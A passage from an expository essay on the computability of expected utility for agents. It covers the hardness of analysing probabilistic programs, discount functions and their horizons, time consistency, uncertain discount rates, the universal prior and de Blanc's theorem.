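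$$K - K_\gamma \le 2^{-N} + (1-\gamma)\,T.$$

We can make the right-hand side as small as we like by choosing a large $N$ and then a $\gamma$ close enough to 1. This proves that $K_\gamma$ converges to $K$, but using this inequality as a stopping rule requires a value for $T$. No program can compute $T$, or even an upper bound on it, from $N$. If one could, we could run the first $N$ programs for that many steps and know that any still running would never halt.

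A better estimate of the gap between $K_\gamma$ and $K$ wouldn't help. If a program could find, for every error bound, a $\gamma$ that puts $K_\gamma$ within that bound of $K$, we could compute $K$ by computing $K_\gamma$, but $K$ is not computable.

The discounted totals can also give a false impression of having converged. Suppose that program 3 halts at step 1,000,000. It contributes 0.125 to $K$, but much less to most of the discounted totals:

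| $\gamma$ | Contribution of program 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.999 or 0.9999 | Less than $10^{-40}$ |
| 0.99999 | 0.000006 |
| 0.999999 | 0.046 |
| 0.9999999 | 0.113 |

Someone who stopped at 0.99999 because this world had added almost nothing so far would miss an eighth of a unit.

### Programs that make random choices

Computer scientists have met the same difficulty in a more practical setting, with probabilistic programs, which are ordinary programs that can also toss coins. These describe randomized algorithms, cryptographic methods and the models used in machine learning. Each possible sequence of coin tosses corresponds to a possible world, and the number the program outputs when it stops corresponds to the utility of that world. Runs that never stop count as 0. The expected outcome is then an expected utility, and its terms are easy to compute.

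Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, determined how hard it is to compare a program's expected outcome with a given fraction $q$ when its outputs are never negative. Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja (2018), in *On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs*, extended these results to any computable, non-negative payoff and classified the difficulty of deciding whether the expected payoff is finite. Difficulty here means a question's level in the arithmetical hierarchy from the first section. A question is complete for a level if it belongs to that level and a program can translate any other question at that level into it.

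| Question about the expected outcome | Level |
|---|---|
| Is it greater than $q$? | $\Sigma_1$-complete |
| Is it less than $q$? | $\Sigma_2$-complete |
| Is it exactly $q$? | $\Pi_2$-complete |
| Is it finite? | $\Sigma_2$-complete |

To confirm that the expected outcome is greater than $q$, we run the program on more and more coin-toss sequences for more and more steps, adding probability times output for each run that stops. Once the total passes $q$, the claim is confirmed, because the total can't decrease. But we can't always refute the claim. Given any ordinary program $Q$, we can write a probabilistic program that tosses a fair coin, outputs 1 after heads, and after tails runs $Q$ and outputs 1 only if $Q$ halts. The expected outcome is 1 if $Q$ halts and 1/2 if it doesn't, so deciding whether it is greater than 1/2 would solve the halting problem.

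Upper limits are harder to confirm because no finite part of the calculation is enough. If the running total has reached 0.6, showing that the expected outcome is less than 0.7 requires knowing that the unfinished runs will together add less than 0.1. This means there must be some positive margin by which the running total stays below 0.7 at every later stage. The claim has the form "there exists, for all", which makes it $\Sigma_2$.

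Even a halting oracle would only partly help. We could ask it whether the running total ever passes $q$, which would tell us whether the expected outcome is at most $q$. To show that the expected outcome is less than $q$, we would ask the same question about fractions below $q$, moving closer each time. If the outcome is exactly $q$, this search never ends. Avanzini, Moser and colleagues find the same difference for programs that mix classical and quantum computation, where "at most $q$" is $\Pi_1$-complete and "less than $q$" is $\Sigma_2$-complete.

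Any single expected outcome is still no harder to approximate than $K$. If it is finite, it is lower semicomputable and therefore limit computable. The higher level applies to answering the question for every program and every $q$, including cases where the expected outcome exactly equals $q$.

Kaminski and Katoen use a program that always has such a borderline case to prove that the higher level is unavoidable. The program is built from any ordinary program $Q$, whose inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. It picks input $i$ with probability $2^{-(i+1)}$ and, independently, a number of steps $k$ with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$. It outputs $2^{k+1}$ if $Q$ halts on input $i$ after exactly $k$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The large output cancels the small probability of picking the right $k$, so each input on which $Q$ halts adds $2^{-(i+1)}$ to the expected outcome. The total is exactly 1 if $Q$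 halts on every input, and less than 1 if $Q$ runs forever on at least one. Deciding whether the total is 1 is therefore as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on all of its inputs.

Those outputs have no upper limit, but capping payoffs would not make the problem easier. Kaminski and colleagues also consider a program that picks an input $i$ at random, runs $Q$ on it with no time limit, and pays 1 if $Q$ halts. The expected payoff is again 1 if and only if $Q$ halts on every input. The payoffs here are small but can arrive at any time, as in the undiscounted halting example.

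An agent that can rule out both problems can compute the answer. Suppose no payoff exceeds some known number $B$, and the program stops with probability 1. We follow all possible runs in parallel and track the total probability of those that have not finished. They can contribute at most $B$ times that probability, so we stop when this product is below the permitted error. We don't need to know in advance how quickly the unfinished probability will shrink, because we track it as we go.

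The result on finiteness means that no program can carry out the previous section's existence check in every case. Kaminski and Katoen had already shown this for a program's expected running time, which is also the expected total for an agent that receives 1 at every step until its world ends. Their probabilistic program simulates $Q$ on one input after another, and tosses a coin after each simulated step to decide whether to continue. Whenever $Q$ halts on an input, the program idles for $2^x$ steps, where $x$ is the number of tosses so far. The chance of getting that far is $2^{-x}$, so each halt adds 1 to the expected running time. The expected running time is therefore infinite if $Q$ halts on every input, and finite if $Q$ runs forever on some input, because the program then never reaches the inputs after it.

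Possible losses make the problem harder, because even a lower limit $q$ on the expected gain minus the expected loss requires an upper limit on the expected loss. *Variance*, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average, has the same problem because it is the expected square of the outcome minus the square of the expected outcome. *Inferring Covariances for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) proves that both lower and upper limits on variance are $\Sigma_2$-complete.

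These results concern procedures that must work for every program, but we can often prove an upper limit for a particular program. Kaminski and Katoen's *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost–Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* suggests looking for classes of programs where we can decide whether a proposed margin holds at all later stages. For such a class, a procedure can list upper limits as well as lower ones until they are close enough together.

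### Tail bounds an agent can use

An agent can get a tail bound from several kinds of knowledge about its situation. The next section deals with those that come from a discount function. The others include:

- A limit on payoffs and a computable remaining probability. If no world's utility is larger than $B$ in size, and the worlds not yet added have a total probability of $p$, they can change the answer by at most $Bp$. The agent must also be able to compute the utility of each world that it adds.
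- A growth rate that the probabilities outpace. If world $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and a utility of at most $1.5^n$ in size, its term is at most $0.75^n$, and the worlds after the first $N$ contribute at most $3 \times 0.75^N$. Twenty worlds bring this below 0.01. If utilities can grow as fast as $2^n$, as in the St Petersburg gamble, this bound disappears.
- A minimum hazard of ending. Suppose that after each step the world ends with probability at least $h$, whatever has happened before, and that no reward is larger than 1 in size. The rewards from step $T$ onwards then contribute at most $(1-h)^T/h$ to the expected total, even without discounting. With a hazard of 1%, 917 steps are enough for an error of 0.01.

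The hazard must have a known minimum; it isn't enough that the world is sure to end. Kaminski and colleagues give the example of a counter that starts at 10 and goes up or down by 1 with each toss of a fair coin until it reaches 0. It reaches 0 with probability 1, but the expected number of tosses is infinite, so an agent that receives 1 per toss has an infinite expected total.

A running total that seems to settle and then moves is one sign that a tail bound is missing. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that for every $n \geq 2$, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. Suppose that one world yields a utility of 1 when a program that tests $n = 2, 3, 4, \dots$ in turn finds an exception. The first exception is 906,150,257. An agent that stopped after a hundred million tests because the total hadn't changed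 would underestimate expected utility by that world's entire probability.

Another world might yield utility when a program finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists. After a hundred million tests, both searches have produced nothing, so the agent can't stop adding just because the total hasn't changed.

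## Choosing a discount function and a cut-off time

A discount function gives each timestep $t$ a non-negative weight $d(t)$. The discounted total of an endless sequence of rewards is the sum of $d(t)\,r(t)$. Suppose a program can compute every reward in some world, and no reward has absolute value greater than $R$. The total exists if the weights have a finite sum. To compute it, the agent also needs a tail bound, which here is a program that takes any error $\varepsilon$ and finds a cut-off $T$ such that the weights from step $T$ onwards add up to at most $\varepsilon/R$.

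Computable weights with a finite sum don't guarantee that such a program exists. Suppose we run all programs in parallel, as in the first section, and set $d(t) = 2^{-n}$ if program $n$ is the next to halt after $t$ others have halted. We can compute each weight by waiting for one more program to halt, and the weights add up to $K$. An agent that receives 1 at every step then has a discounted total of $K$, which no program can compute. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes a computable discount function so that discounted sums of rewards are computable. This also requires the sum of the weights to be computable, as it is for all the standard discount functions that Leike lists. The agent can then find $T$ by subtracting the weights it has already used from the sum.

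### How far ahead to look

Under geometric discounting, the weights from step $T$ onwards add up to $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. The rewards after the cut-off can therefore change the total by at most $R\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. If we require this to be at most $\varepsilon$ and take logarithms, we get

$$T \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(R/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

For $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives 66 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, 917 at 0.99 and 11,508 at 0.999. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 in this way adds far more steps than reducing $\varepsilon$ does. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each further decimal place of accuracy adds about 230 steps, and doubling the largest possible reward adds about 69.

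Leike defines the effective horizon relative to the remaining weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 99% of that weight lies in the next 459 steps, whether the agent is at step 0 or step 1,000,000. The cut-off of 917 steps is longer because it allows an error of 0.01 in the total, which is one part in ten thousand when the weights add up to 100.

Other discount functions can require far more or far fewer steps. The table gives the number of steps needed for an error of 0.01 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The weights start at step 1 or 2 where a formula would otherwise divide by zero.

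| Weight at step $t$ | Sum of the weights | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first $m$ steps, then 0 | $m$ | $m$ |
| $0.99^t$ | 100 | 917 |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | Finite | About 28 |
| $1/t^2$ | Finite | About 100 |
| $1/(t(\ln t)^2)$ | Finite | About $e^{100}$ |
| $1/t$ | Infinite | No number is enough |

With weights of $1/t$, every doubling of the number of steps adds about 0.69 to the sum of the weights, so the sum grows without limit. With weights of $1/t^2$, the weights after step $T$ add up to slightly less than $1/T$.

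The weights $1/(t(\ln t)^2)$ also have a computable tail, of about $1/\ln T$, but it shrinks so slowly that halving the error requires squaring the number of steps. After a billion steps the possible error is still almost 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about $e^{100}$, or $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, steps. The total is computable by the definition in the first section, but nobody could add enough terms to compute it to two decimal places.

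Economists often use hyperbolic weights, $1/(1+\kappa t)$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more impatience. For large $t$, these weights shrink like $1/t$, so their sum is infinite. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) suggests raising the denominator to a power $\beta$ greater than 1, which makes the sum finite and changes little else if $\beta$ is close to 1. However, with $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta = 1.1$, reducing the error from cutting off the sum to 0.01 takes about $10^{30}$ steps.

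Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) includes a discount function with an even longer horizon. It gives step $t$ the weight $2^{-\ell(t)}$, where $\ell(t)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number $t$. (This length is usually written $K(t)$, but $K$ already has another meaning here.) If no valid program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. They don't decline steadily, since a very large number such as $2^{1000}$ can have a short program, and that step can then have more weight than a much earlier one whose digits have no pattern.

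No program can find cut-offs for these weights. Suppose a program could output, for every $n$, a step $T(n)$ such that the weights from that step onwards add up to less than $2^{-n}$. We could then describe $T(n)$ by giving that program and $n$, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. The weight of step $T(n)$ alone would then be at least a constant times $1/n^2$, which exceeds $2^{-n}$ when $n$ is large. So the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function as the error shrinks. Leike and Hutter allow this discount function in their 2015 paper because they require only that a program can approach the weights from below. Leike later required computable weights, which excludes it.

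### Plans that the agent abandons

An agent can recalculate its best plan at every step, and the new plan may differ from the old one. A discount function is time-consistent if an agent that always follows its current best plan never switches to a different one, except when the two are tied.

Suppose an agent prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days. Many people have this preference but reverse it when the 100 dollars is available today and the 110 dollars tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights with $\kappa = 0.2$ per day produce exactly this pattern:

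| | Value of 100 dollars | Value of 110 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first payment | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 5 days before | 50 | 50 |
| On the day | 100 | 91.7 |

The agent planned to wait, but it switches to the earlier payment when fewer than five days remain. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.95$ per day, the later payment is always worth 1.045 times as much as the earlier one, so the agent waits as planned.

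Lattimore and Hutter characterize all the discount functions that avoid such reversals. Let $d_k(t)$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a positive constant $c_k$ such that

$$d_k(t) = c_k\,d_0(t) \quad\text{for all } t \ge k.$$

If this holds, then moving to step $k$ only multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same number, which can't change their order. If it fails, some pair of future steps has different relative weights at step 0 and at step $k$, so we can choose a reward for each that makes the agent prefer one reward when it evaluates them at step 0 and the other when it evaluates them at step $k$.

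Suppose the weights depend only on the delay, so that $d_k(t) = d(t-k)$. For $k = 1$, the condition becomes $d(t-1) = c_1 d(t)$, which means each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. Geometric discounting is therefore the only time-consistent discounting that depends only on delay. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to the economist Robert Strotz.

But an agent can also assign weights to fixed time steps rather than to delays. If it gives step 1,000 the same weight whether it is now at step 0 or step 999, it is time-consistent whatever the weights are. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that consistency depends on whether the discounting uses relative or objective time, not on the shape of the curve. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes the same distinction for horizons. An agent that cares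 about everything up to a fixed final step is consistent, while one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead isn't.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a sliding horizon makes an agent wait forever. The agent can collect a single reward now or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 at step 0 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. If the agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next one, it waits at step 0 because it intends to collect 2/3 at step 1. At step 1 it waits again because it could collect 3/4 at step 2, and the same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never receives a reward. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ compares the discounted values 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075, 0.5832 and so on, and collects 3/4 at step 2. Game-playing programs commonly look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably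 because few games have rewards with this structure.

With the cut-offs above, an agent that recalculates at every step and always looks 917 steps ahead also has a sliding horizon. But Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent loses little by changing its plans if its weights change only slightly from step to step. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a horizon of 917 steps, their theorem limits the agent's lifetime loss to about 0.02, judged by its weights at step 0. The two-step agent loses everything because the weight it ignores is as large as the weight it counts.

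An agent that knows it will change its mind can also plan around this. It might give up some utility to bind itself to a policy, or treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose the best response to what they will do. Lattimore and Hutter show that such a game always has a solution.

Tying weights to dates preserves consistency but can make the horizon grow. If step $t$ has weight $1/(t(t+1))$, the weights from step $t$ onwards sum to $1/t$. To cover 99% of the remaining weight, the agent must look 99 steps ahead at step 1, but 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter consider a growing horizon legitimate because people generally become less short-sighted with age.

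It makes learning harder, though. The same paper proves that with these weights, no policy, computable or not, comes to act optimally on average in every computable deterministic environment. A long run of apparently bad actions might lead to a better future, and the agent can rule this out only by trying runs about as long as its horizon. The horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so these trials take up a fixed share of its life so far, and the loss from them never becomes negligible. With geometric discounting, a suitable policy exists, but it isn't computable.

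### When the discount rate is uncertain

Suppose the agent settles on geometric discounting but doesn't know which rate to use. Economists usually write the weight of a benefit $t$ years away as $e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is the discount rate, so a rate of 4% corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.96. The agent can average these weights over the possible values of $r$.

The average weight declines more slowly than it would at the average rate. If 1% and 7% are equally likely, the two weights after 100 years are 0.368 and 0.001. Their average is 0.184, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%, not 4%, because the weight at 7% adds almost nothing to the average by then. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the same effect among people who disagree about the rate, where everyone's opinion counts equally in the short run but the opinions of patient people dominate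 in the very long run.

If there is a lowest possible rate and it is above zero, the averaged weights still have a finite sum. Otherwise the answer depends on how much probability lies near zero. A common model is the gamma distribution, a curve over positive rates with a long right tail. If it has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected weight is

$$\left(1 + \frac{t\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)^{-\mu^2/\sigma^2}.$$

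For large $t$ this behaves like a power of $1/t$, and the sum is finite only if the power is greater than 1, which requires $\mu > \sigma$. With a standard deviation of 3%, a mean of 4% gives a power of 1.78, which meets this condition, but a mean of 2% gives only 0.44. When $\mu = \sigma$, the formula becomes $1/(1+\mu t)$, which is hyperbolic discounting.

We can see why by summing over time first and then averaging over the possible rates. At a known rate $r$, a steady income of 1 per year is worth about $1/r$, which is finite for every $r$ above zero. But the average of $1/r$ is infinite if rates near zero are likely enough, as they are when all rates from 0 to 8% are equally likely. The St Petersburg gamble likewise has an infinite average even though every possible payoff is finite.

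In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) based a numerical example on the opinions of 2,160 economists about the right discount rate. Their answers had a mean of 3.96% and a standard deviation of 2.94%, and a gamma distribution fitted them reasonably well. With that distribution, the effective rate falls from 3.96% today to about 1.2% after 100 years and 0.5% after 300, even though each economist believes in a constant rate.

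The fitted curve has a power of 1.81, so it passes the test. Under this curve, a permanent income of 1 per year is worth about 56, compared with 25 at a constant rate of 3.96%. But the cut-off for an error of 0.01 is about 1.8 million years, compared with about 200 years at the constant rate.

Whether the sum is finite depends on how we treat a few extreme survey answers. With the fitted curve, it is finite. But three of the economists gave negative rates, so if we instead averaged the weights implied by the individual answers, those three weights would grow exponentially and the sum would be infinite. Even a single answer of exactly zero would make it infinite, because that answer's weight would stay at 1 and the average could never fall below 1/2,160.

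A later survey of 197 experts by Drupp and colleagues (2015) found a lower mean of 2.25%. This mean would fail the test if combined with Weitzman's standard deviation. The experts may disagree less than that standard deviation implies, since 92% of them were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

It is also unclear whether averaging weights is the right response. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, argues that no social preference within the standard framework of discounted expected utility supports Weitzman's rule in general. If the answers are noisy estimates of one true rate, collecting more of them reduces the uncertainty, and the effective rate hardly declines. But if they express different values, collecting more does not remove the disagreement.

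Discount rates can also change over time. In *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009) model an agent that can't be sure of its future rates, because each period the rate goes up or down by a fixed factor with equal probability. The expected weight then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is even slower than $1/t$, so any permanent income has infinite value.

The result depends on letting the rate wander. Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2014), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, analysed a model in which random shocks move the rate but it always drifts back towards a mean $m$. If $k$ is the size of the shocks and $\alpha$ is the speed of the return, the expected weight eventually declines at the constant rate

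$$r_\infty = m - \frac{k^2}{2\alpha^2}.$$

The sum is finite if the long-run rate $r_\infty$ is positive. The model was fitted to between 87 and 318 years of interest rates from 14 countries. For the United States, a mean rate of 2.6% gave a long-run rate of 2.1%. For Spain, a mean of 5.7% gave a long-run rate of −6.4%. The long-run rate was also negative for four other countries, and the expected weights for all five eventually grow. Two histories with the same spread of rates around their mean can have very different long-run rates if deviations last longer in one than in the other.

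### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Lattimore and Hutter mention a justification for geometric discounting that also explains these averages. Suppose that after each step the process continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise ends, with no further rewards. It reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so its expected undiscounted total reward equals the expected discounted total if the same process never ended. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the process lasts 100 steps on average.

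Any weights $d(t)$ that start at 1 and never increase can be read in the same way, as the probability that the process reaches step $t$. Their sum is the expected number of steps. With weights of $1/(t+1)$, for example, the process is sure to end, but its expected length is infinite.

An uncertain discount rate is then an uncertain hazard of ending, an interpretation that *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) also gives. An agent that has survived for 100 years has evidence that the hazard is low. If it updates its probabilities accordingly, its weight for step $t$ at step $k$ is the original averaged weight for $t$ divided by the one for $k$. The weights for all later steps are divided by the same number, so the agent satisfies the condition for time consistency even if its weights are hyperbolic. It becomes inconsistent only if it returns to its original probabilities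 at every step instead of updating on its survival.

If the world might end, the probabilities of the possible worlds should already include that risk. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ as well would count it twice.

Even when nothing will actually end, the agent can use an imaginary stopping time to estimate its discounted total. It draws a step $N$ at random, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^N$, simulates the world up to that step and records only the reward there. The expected value of this record is

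$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(t),$$

which is the discounted total divided by the sum of the weights. Each simulation is finite, and there is no error from cutting off the future, because every step has some chance of being drawn.

The average of many draws approaches this number. If every record lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of $n$ independent draws is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, by an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, $n \ge \ln(40)/0.0002$ draws are enough, which means at least 18,445.

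This is a poor method for a single world with known rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the draws take about 1.8 million simulated steps in all, while adding up the first 459 weighted rewards gives the same accuracy with certainty. The method is useful when there are many worlds. If the agent can draw a world at random with the right probability before each simulation, 18,445 draws are enough, regardless of the number of worlds or the value of $\gamma$.

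However, this accuracy applies to the normalized value. To estimate the discounted total to within 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent must estimate the normalized value to within 0.0001, which takes about 184 million draws. The agent could instead add up the undiscounted rewards until the stopping step. This estimates the total directly, but the sums have no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply.

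### From computability to impatience

So far, discounting has been a way to make a total computable. One can also argue in the other direction, that if an agent's utility function is computable, the agent must care less and less about the distant future.

Suppose a program computes the utility $U$ of an endless history. It receives the history as an infinite list of actions and percepts, along with an error bound $\varepsilon > 0$, and must halt with a number within $\varepsilon$ of the utility. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that a program can read only a finite initial part of the list before it answers. If it reads only the first $n$ entries, it gives the same answer for every history that begins with them, so the utilities of those histories differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Since this holds for every $\varepsilon$, $U$ is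 continuous, which means that any history sharing a long enough beginning with a given history has a utility as close as we like to that history's utility.

This rules out a utility function that is 1 if someone ever presses a certain button and 0 otherwise. Given a history in which nobody presses it, a program for this function must eventually output a number close to 0, perhaps after reading a million entries. But it would give the same output for a history with the same first million entries in which someone presses the button later, where the utility is 1. Giving the program a finite description of the history, such as a program that generates it, wouldn't help, because deciding from the description whether anyone ever presses the button would solve the halting problem.

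If the agent cares about how soon the first press occurs, it can have a computable utility function. Let the utility be $0.99^t$ if the first press is at step $t$, and 0 if there is none. After 459 steps without a press, the utility must lie between 0 and 0.01.

Continuity lets the required length of the beginning vary from one history to another. If each step has only finitely many possible actions and percepts, then for each $\varepsilon$ a single length $n$ is enough for all histories. Suppose there were no such length. Then there would be arbitrarily long beginnings after which the program still hadn't halted. These beginnings form an infinite tree in which each has only finitely many ways to continue. At least one first entry must therefore lead to infinitely many of them, at least one second entry after it must also lead to infinitely many, and so on. Following these choices gives an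 endless history on which the program never halts, which contradicts our assumption that it always halts.

So a computable utility function has an effective horizon for every allowed error, and an agent can find it by trying $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ until the program halts on every beginning of length $n$. The utility is also bounded, because there are finitely many beginnings of that length and each confines the utility to a narrow range.

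This argument fails without the assumption of finitely many percepts. If the first percept can be any natural number, the utility could equal that number, which is computable but unbounded. Or the utility could be the reward at step $n$, where $n$ is the first percept and the reward lies between 0 and 1. A program can compute this utility by reading $n$ and then looking up the reward, but no single horizon is long enough for all histories. The argument therefore does not apply to De Blanc's agents, whose perceptions are natural numbers.

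The argument also concerns the utility of individual histories, but an agent might be able to compute an expected utility without being able to compute the utility of each history. For example, if the agent knows that at every step someone presses the button with probability at least 1/2, the expected utility of the button function is 1. An agent without such knowledge about its worlds has to get its tail bound from the utility function.

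Wyeth and Hutter also prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Without continuity, they show, an agent can have no best option, as in the first section, even with only two actions per step. This happens if the agent receives an undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it first takes a particular one of them.

None of this requires geometric discounting. The weights $1/t^2$ give a computable utility function. So do the impractical weights $1/(t(\ln t)^2)$, a fixed lifetime, and functions that don't add up rewards, like the one for the first press. The sensitivity to later steps doesn't have to fall steadily either, so an agent may ignore everything before step 1,000,000 and start discounting only from there. Time consistency adds no further restriction, because an agent that always maximizes the same function of whole histories has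 no reason to change its plan.

Economists had reached related conclusions without mentioning programs. Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, assumed that preferences are stationary, meaning that if two sequences begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving the rest one step earlier doesn't change their ranking. With some further axioms, he showed that such preferences must be impatient in at least some cases. If the value of outcomes at one time also doesn't depend on those at other times, the preferences can be represented by a geometrically discounted sum. The geometric form comes from stationarity, which computability doesn't require. Koopmans assumed continuity too, but in his sense two sequences are close only if they are close at every step, so a change in the far future affects closeness as much as the same change today.

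A program needs a kind of continuity in which two reward sequences are close if they agree closely for long enough. Peter Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that under this kind of continuity, an agent that prefers a single reward of 1 now to no rewards at all must also prefer it to the same reward delayed long enough. If we move the reward to step $t$ and let $t$ grow, the sequence agrees with the one without rewards for longer and longer, so by continuity its utility approaches that of receiving nothing. Diamond called this preference eventual impatience. The agent can still be indifferent between a reward today and the same reward at any particular later date, but it can't be indifferent between today and all later dates at once.

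Donald Brown and Lucinda Lewis (1981), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, studied which notions of closeness make every continuous preference short-sighted. In their stronger sense of "short-sighted", an agent that prefers $x$ to $y$ still prefers $x$ after we add any given improvement to $y$, as long as the improvement starts late enough. So a continuity axiom can contain a substantive judgement about the future, which someone who cares equally about all times has reason to reject. An agent that must evaluate any endless history with a program can't choose the axiom freely, because the program has to answer before it has read most of the future.

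## Averaging over every computable world

An agent with a discount function and a limit on rewards can calculate an action's value in any single world whose rewards a program can compute. To calculate expected utility, it must also choose which worlds to average over and assign each one a probability.

An agent that knows little about its surroundings has good reason to consider many possible worlds. It learns by shifting probability towards the worlds that predicted its observations, and this usually works well only if the true world is among those it considers. Leike and Hutter include every world whose probabilities some program can approach from below. This covers all computable worlds, including those that involve chance, so assuming that the true world is included is a weak assumption.

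### The universal prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign the probabilities. In the version that Wyeth and Hutter use, a world $w$ has the weight $2^{-\ell(w)}$, where $\ell(w)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1, as they do in Hutter's discount function, which weights timesteps in the same way.

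An agent with this universal prior makes few wrong predictions in a simple world. Suppose the world is deterministic, every percept is 0 or 1, and the agent always predicts the percept with more weight. Whenever the agent is wrong, it can discard the worlds that made the wrong prediction, which hold at least half the weight of all the worlds that predicted anything. It never discards the true world, so the remaining weight can't fall below $2^{-\ell(w)}$. The agent therefore makes at most $\ell(w)$ mistakes. If the true world has a 100-bit program, the agent makes at most 100 mistakes, however long it lives. Leike gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 times the program's length, from a theorem that also covers worlds with chance.

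This result is about prediction only. An agent gets no evidence of what would have happened after the actions it didn't take.

The weights also depend on the programming language. If a $c$-bit translator converts programs from one language to another, switching languages can lower a world's weight by a factor of at most $2^c$. This doesn't matter in the long run, but $c$ can be large, and Leike proves that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly.

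No program can compute the universal prior. Suppose one could compute the probability that the percepts begin with any given string of 0s and 1s. We could then write a program that always prints whichever digit is less likely to come next. The prior probability of its first $t$ digits would be at most $2^{-t}$. But this program has a fixed length $s$, so the probability must also be at least $2^{-s}$, which is impossible once $t$ exceeds $s$. We can still approach the prior from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight when it finishes printing the string.

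As the first section showed, the functions that some program computes on every input are countable, but no program can list programs for exactly these functions. A program can only list all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. The agent therefore has a list of candidate worlds but no general way to tell which of the listed programs halt on every input. Because of this, averaging over the worlds fails if utility is unbounded.

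### De Blanc's theorem

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc models a world as a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent chooses an input, the world returns an output, and the agent's utility depends only on that output. The agent has already tested finitely many inputs, and it gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results.

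All programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a program is valid if it halts on every input and fits the results. The prior doesn't have to be computable, but it needs a computable lower bound. That is, some program must output, for every $n$, a fraction $b(n)$ that is positive and no greater than the prior probability of program $n$'s function whenever program $n$ is valid.

Many priors meet this condition. For example, we can give each valid program $n$ the weight $2^{-n}$, combine the weights of programs that compute the same function, and divide by the total. No program can compute the total, because its binary digits show which programs are valid. But the total is at most 1, so dividing by it doesn't lower any weight. We can therefore use $b(n) = 2^{-n}$. Under the universal prior, a constant times $1/n^2$ works, because describing program $n$ by its number takes about $2\log_2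 n$ bits plus a constant.

De Blanc's theorem implies that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untested input $k$ is undefined. The proof has three steps.

The first step is to define a function $B$ that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Let $B(n)$ be the largest output that any of the programs 1 to $n$ gives on input $k$, ignoring programs that never halt on it. This is a variant of the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Suppose $B$ exceeded some computable function $f$ only finitely often. Then we could add a constant to $f$ and get a computable function $F$ that is greater than $B$ everywhere. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so for some $m$, program $m$ outputs $F(m)$ on every input. That makes $B(m)$ at least $F(m)$, which is a contradiction.

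The second step turns large outputs into worlds with large utilities. For any program $n$, we write a new program that returns the known results on the tested inputs. On every other input, it runs program $n$ on $k$ and, if that outputs a value $v$, returns the first number $y$ whose utility has an absolute value of at least $v$. Such a $y$ always exists because utility is unbounded. Let $G(n)$ be the number of the new program. We can compute $G(n)$ even if program $n$ never halts, because this only requires writing the new program, not running it. If program $n$ does halt on $k$, program $G(n)$ is valid, and choosing $k$ in that world yields a utility with an absolute value of at least $v$.

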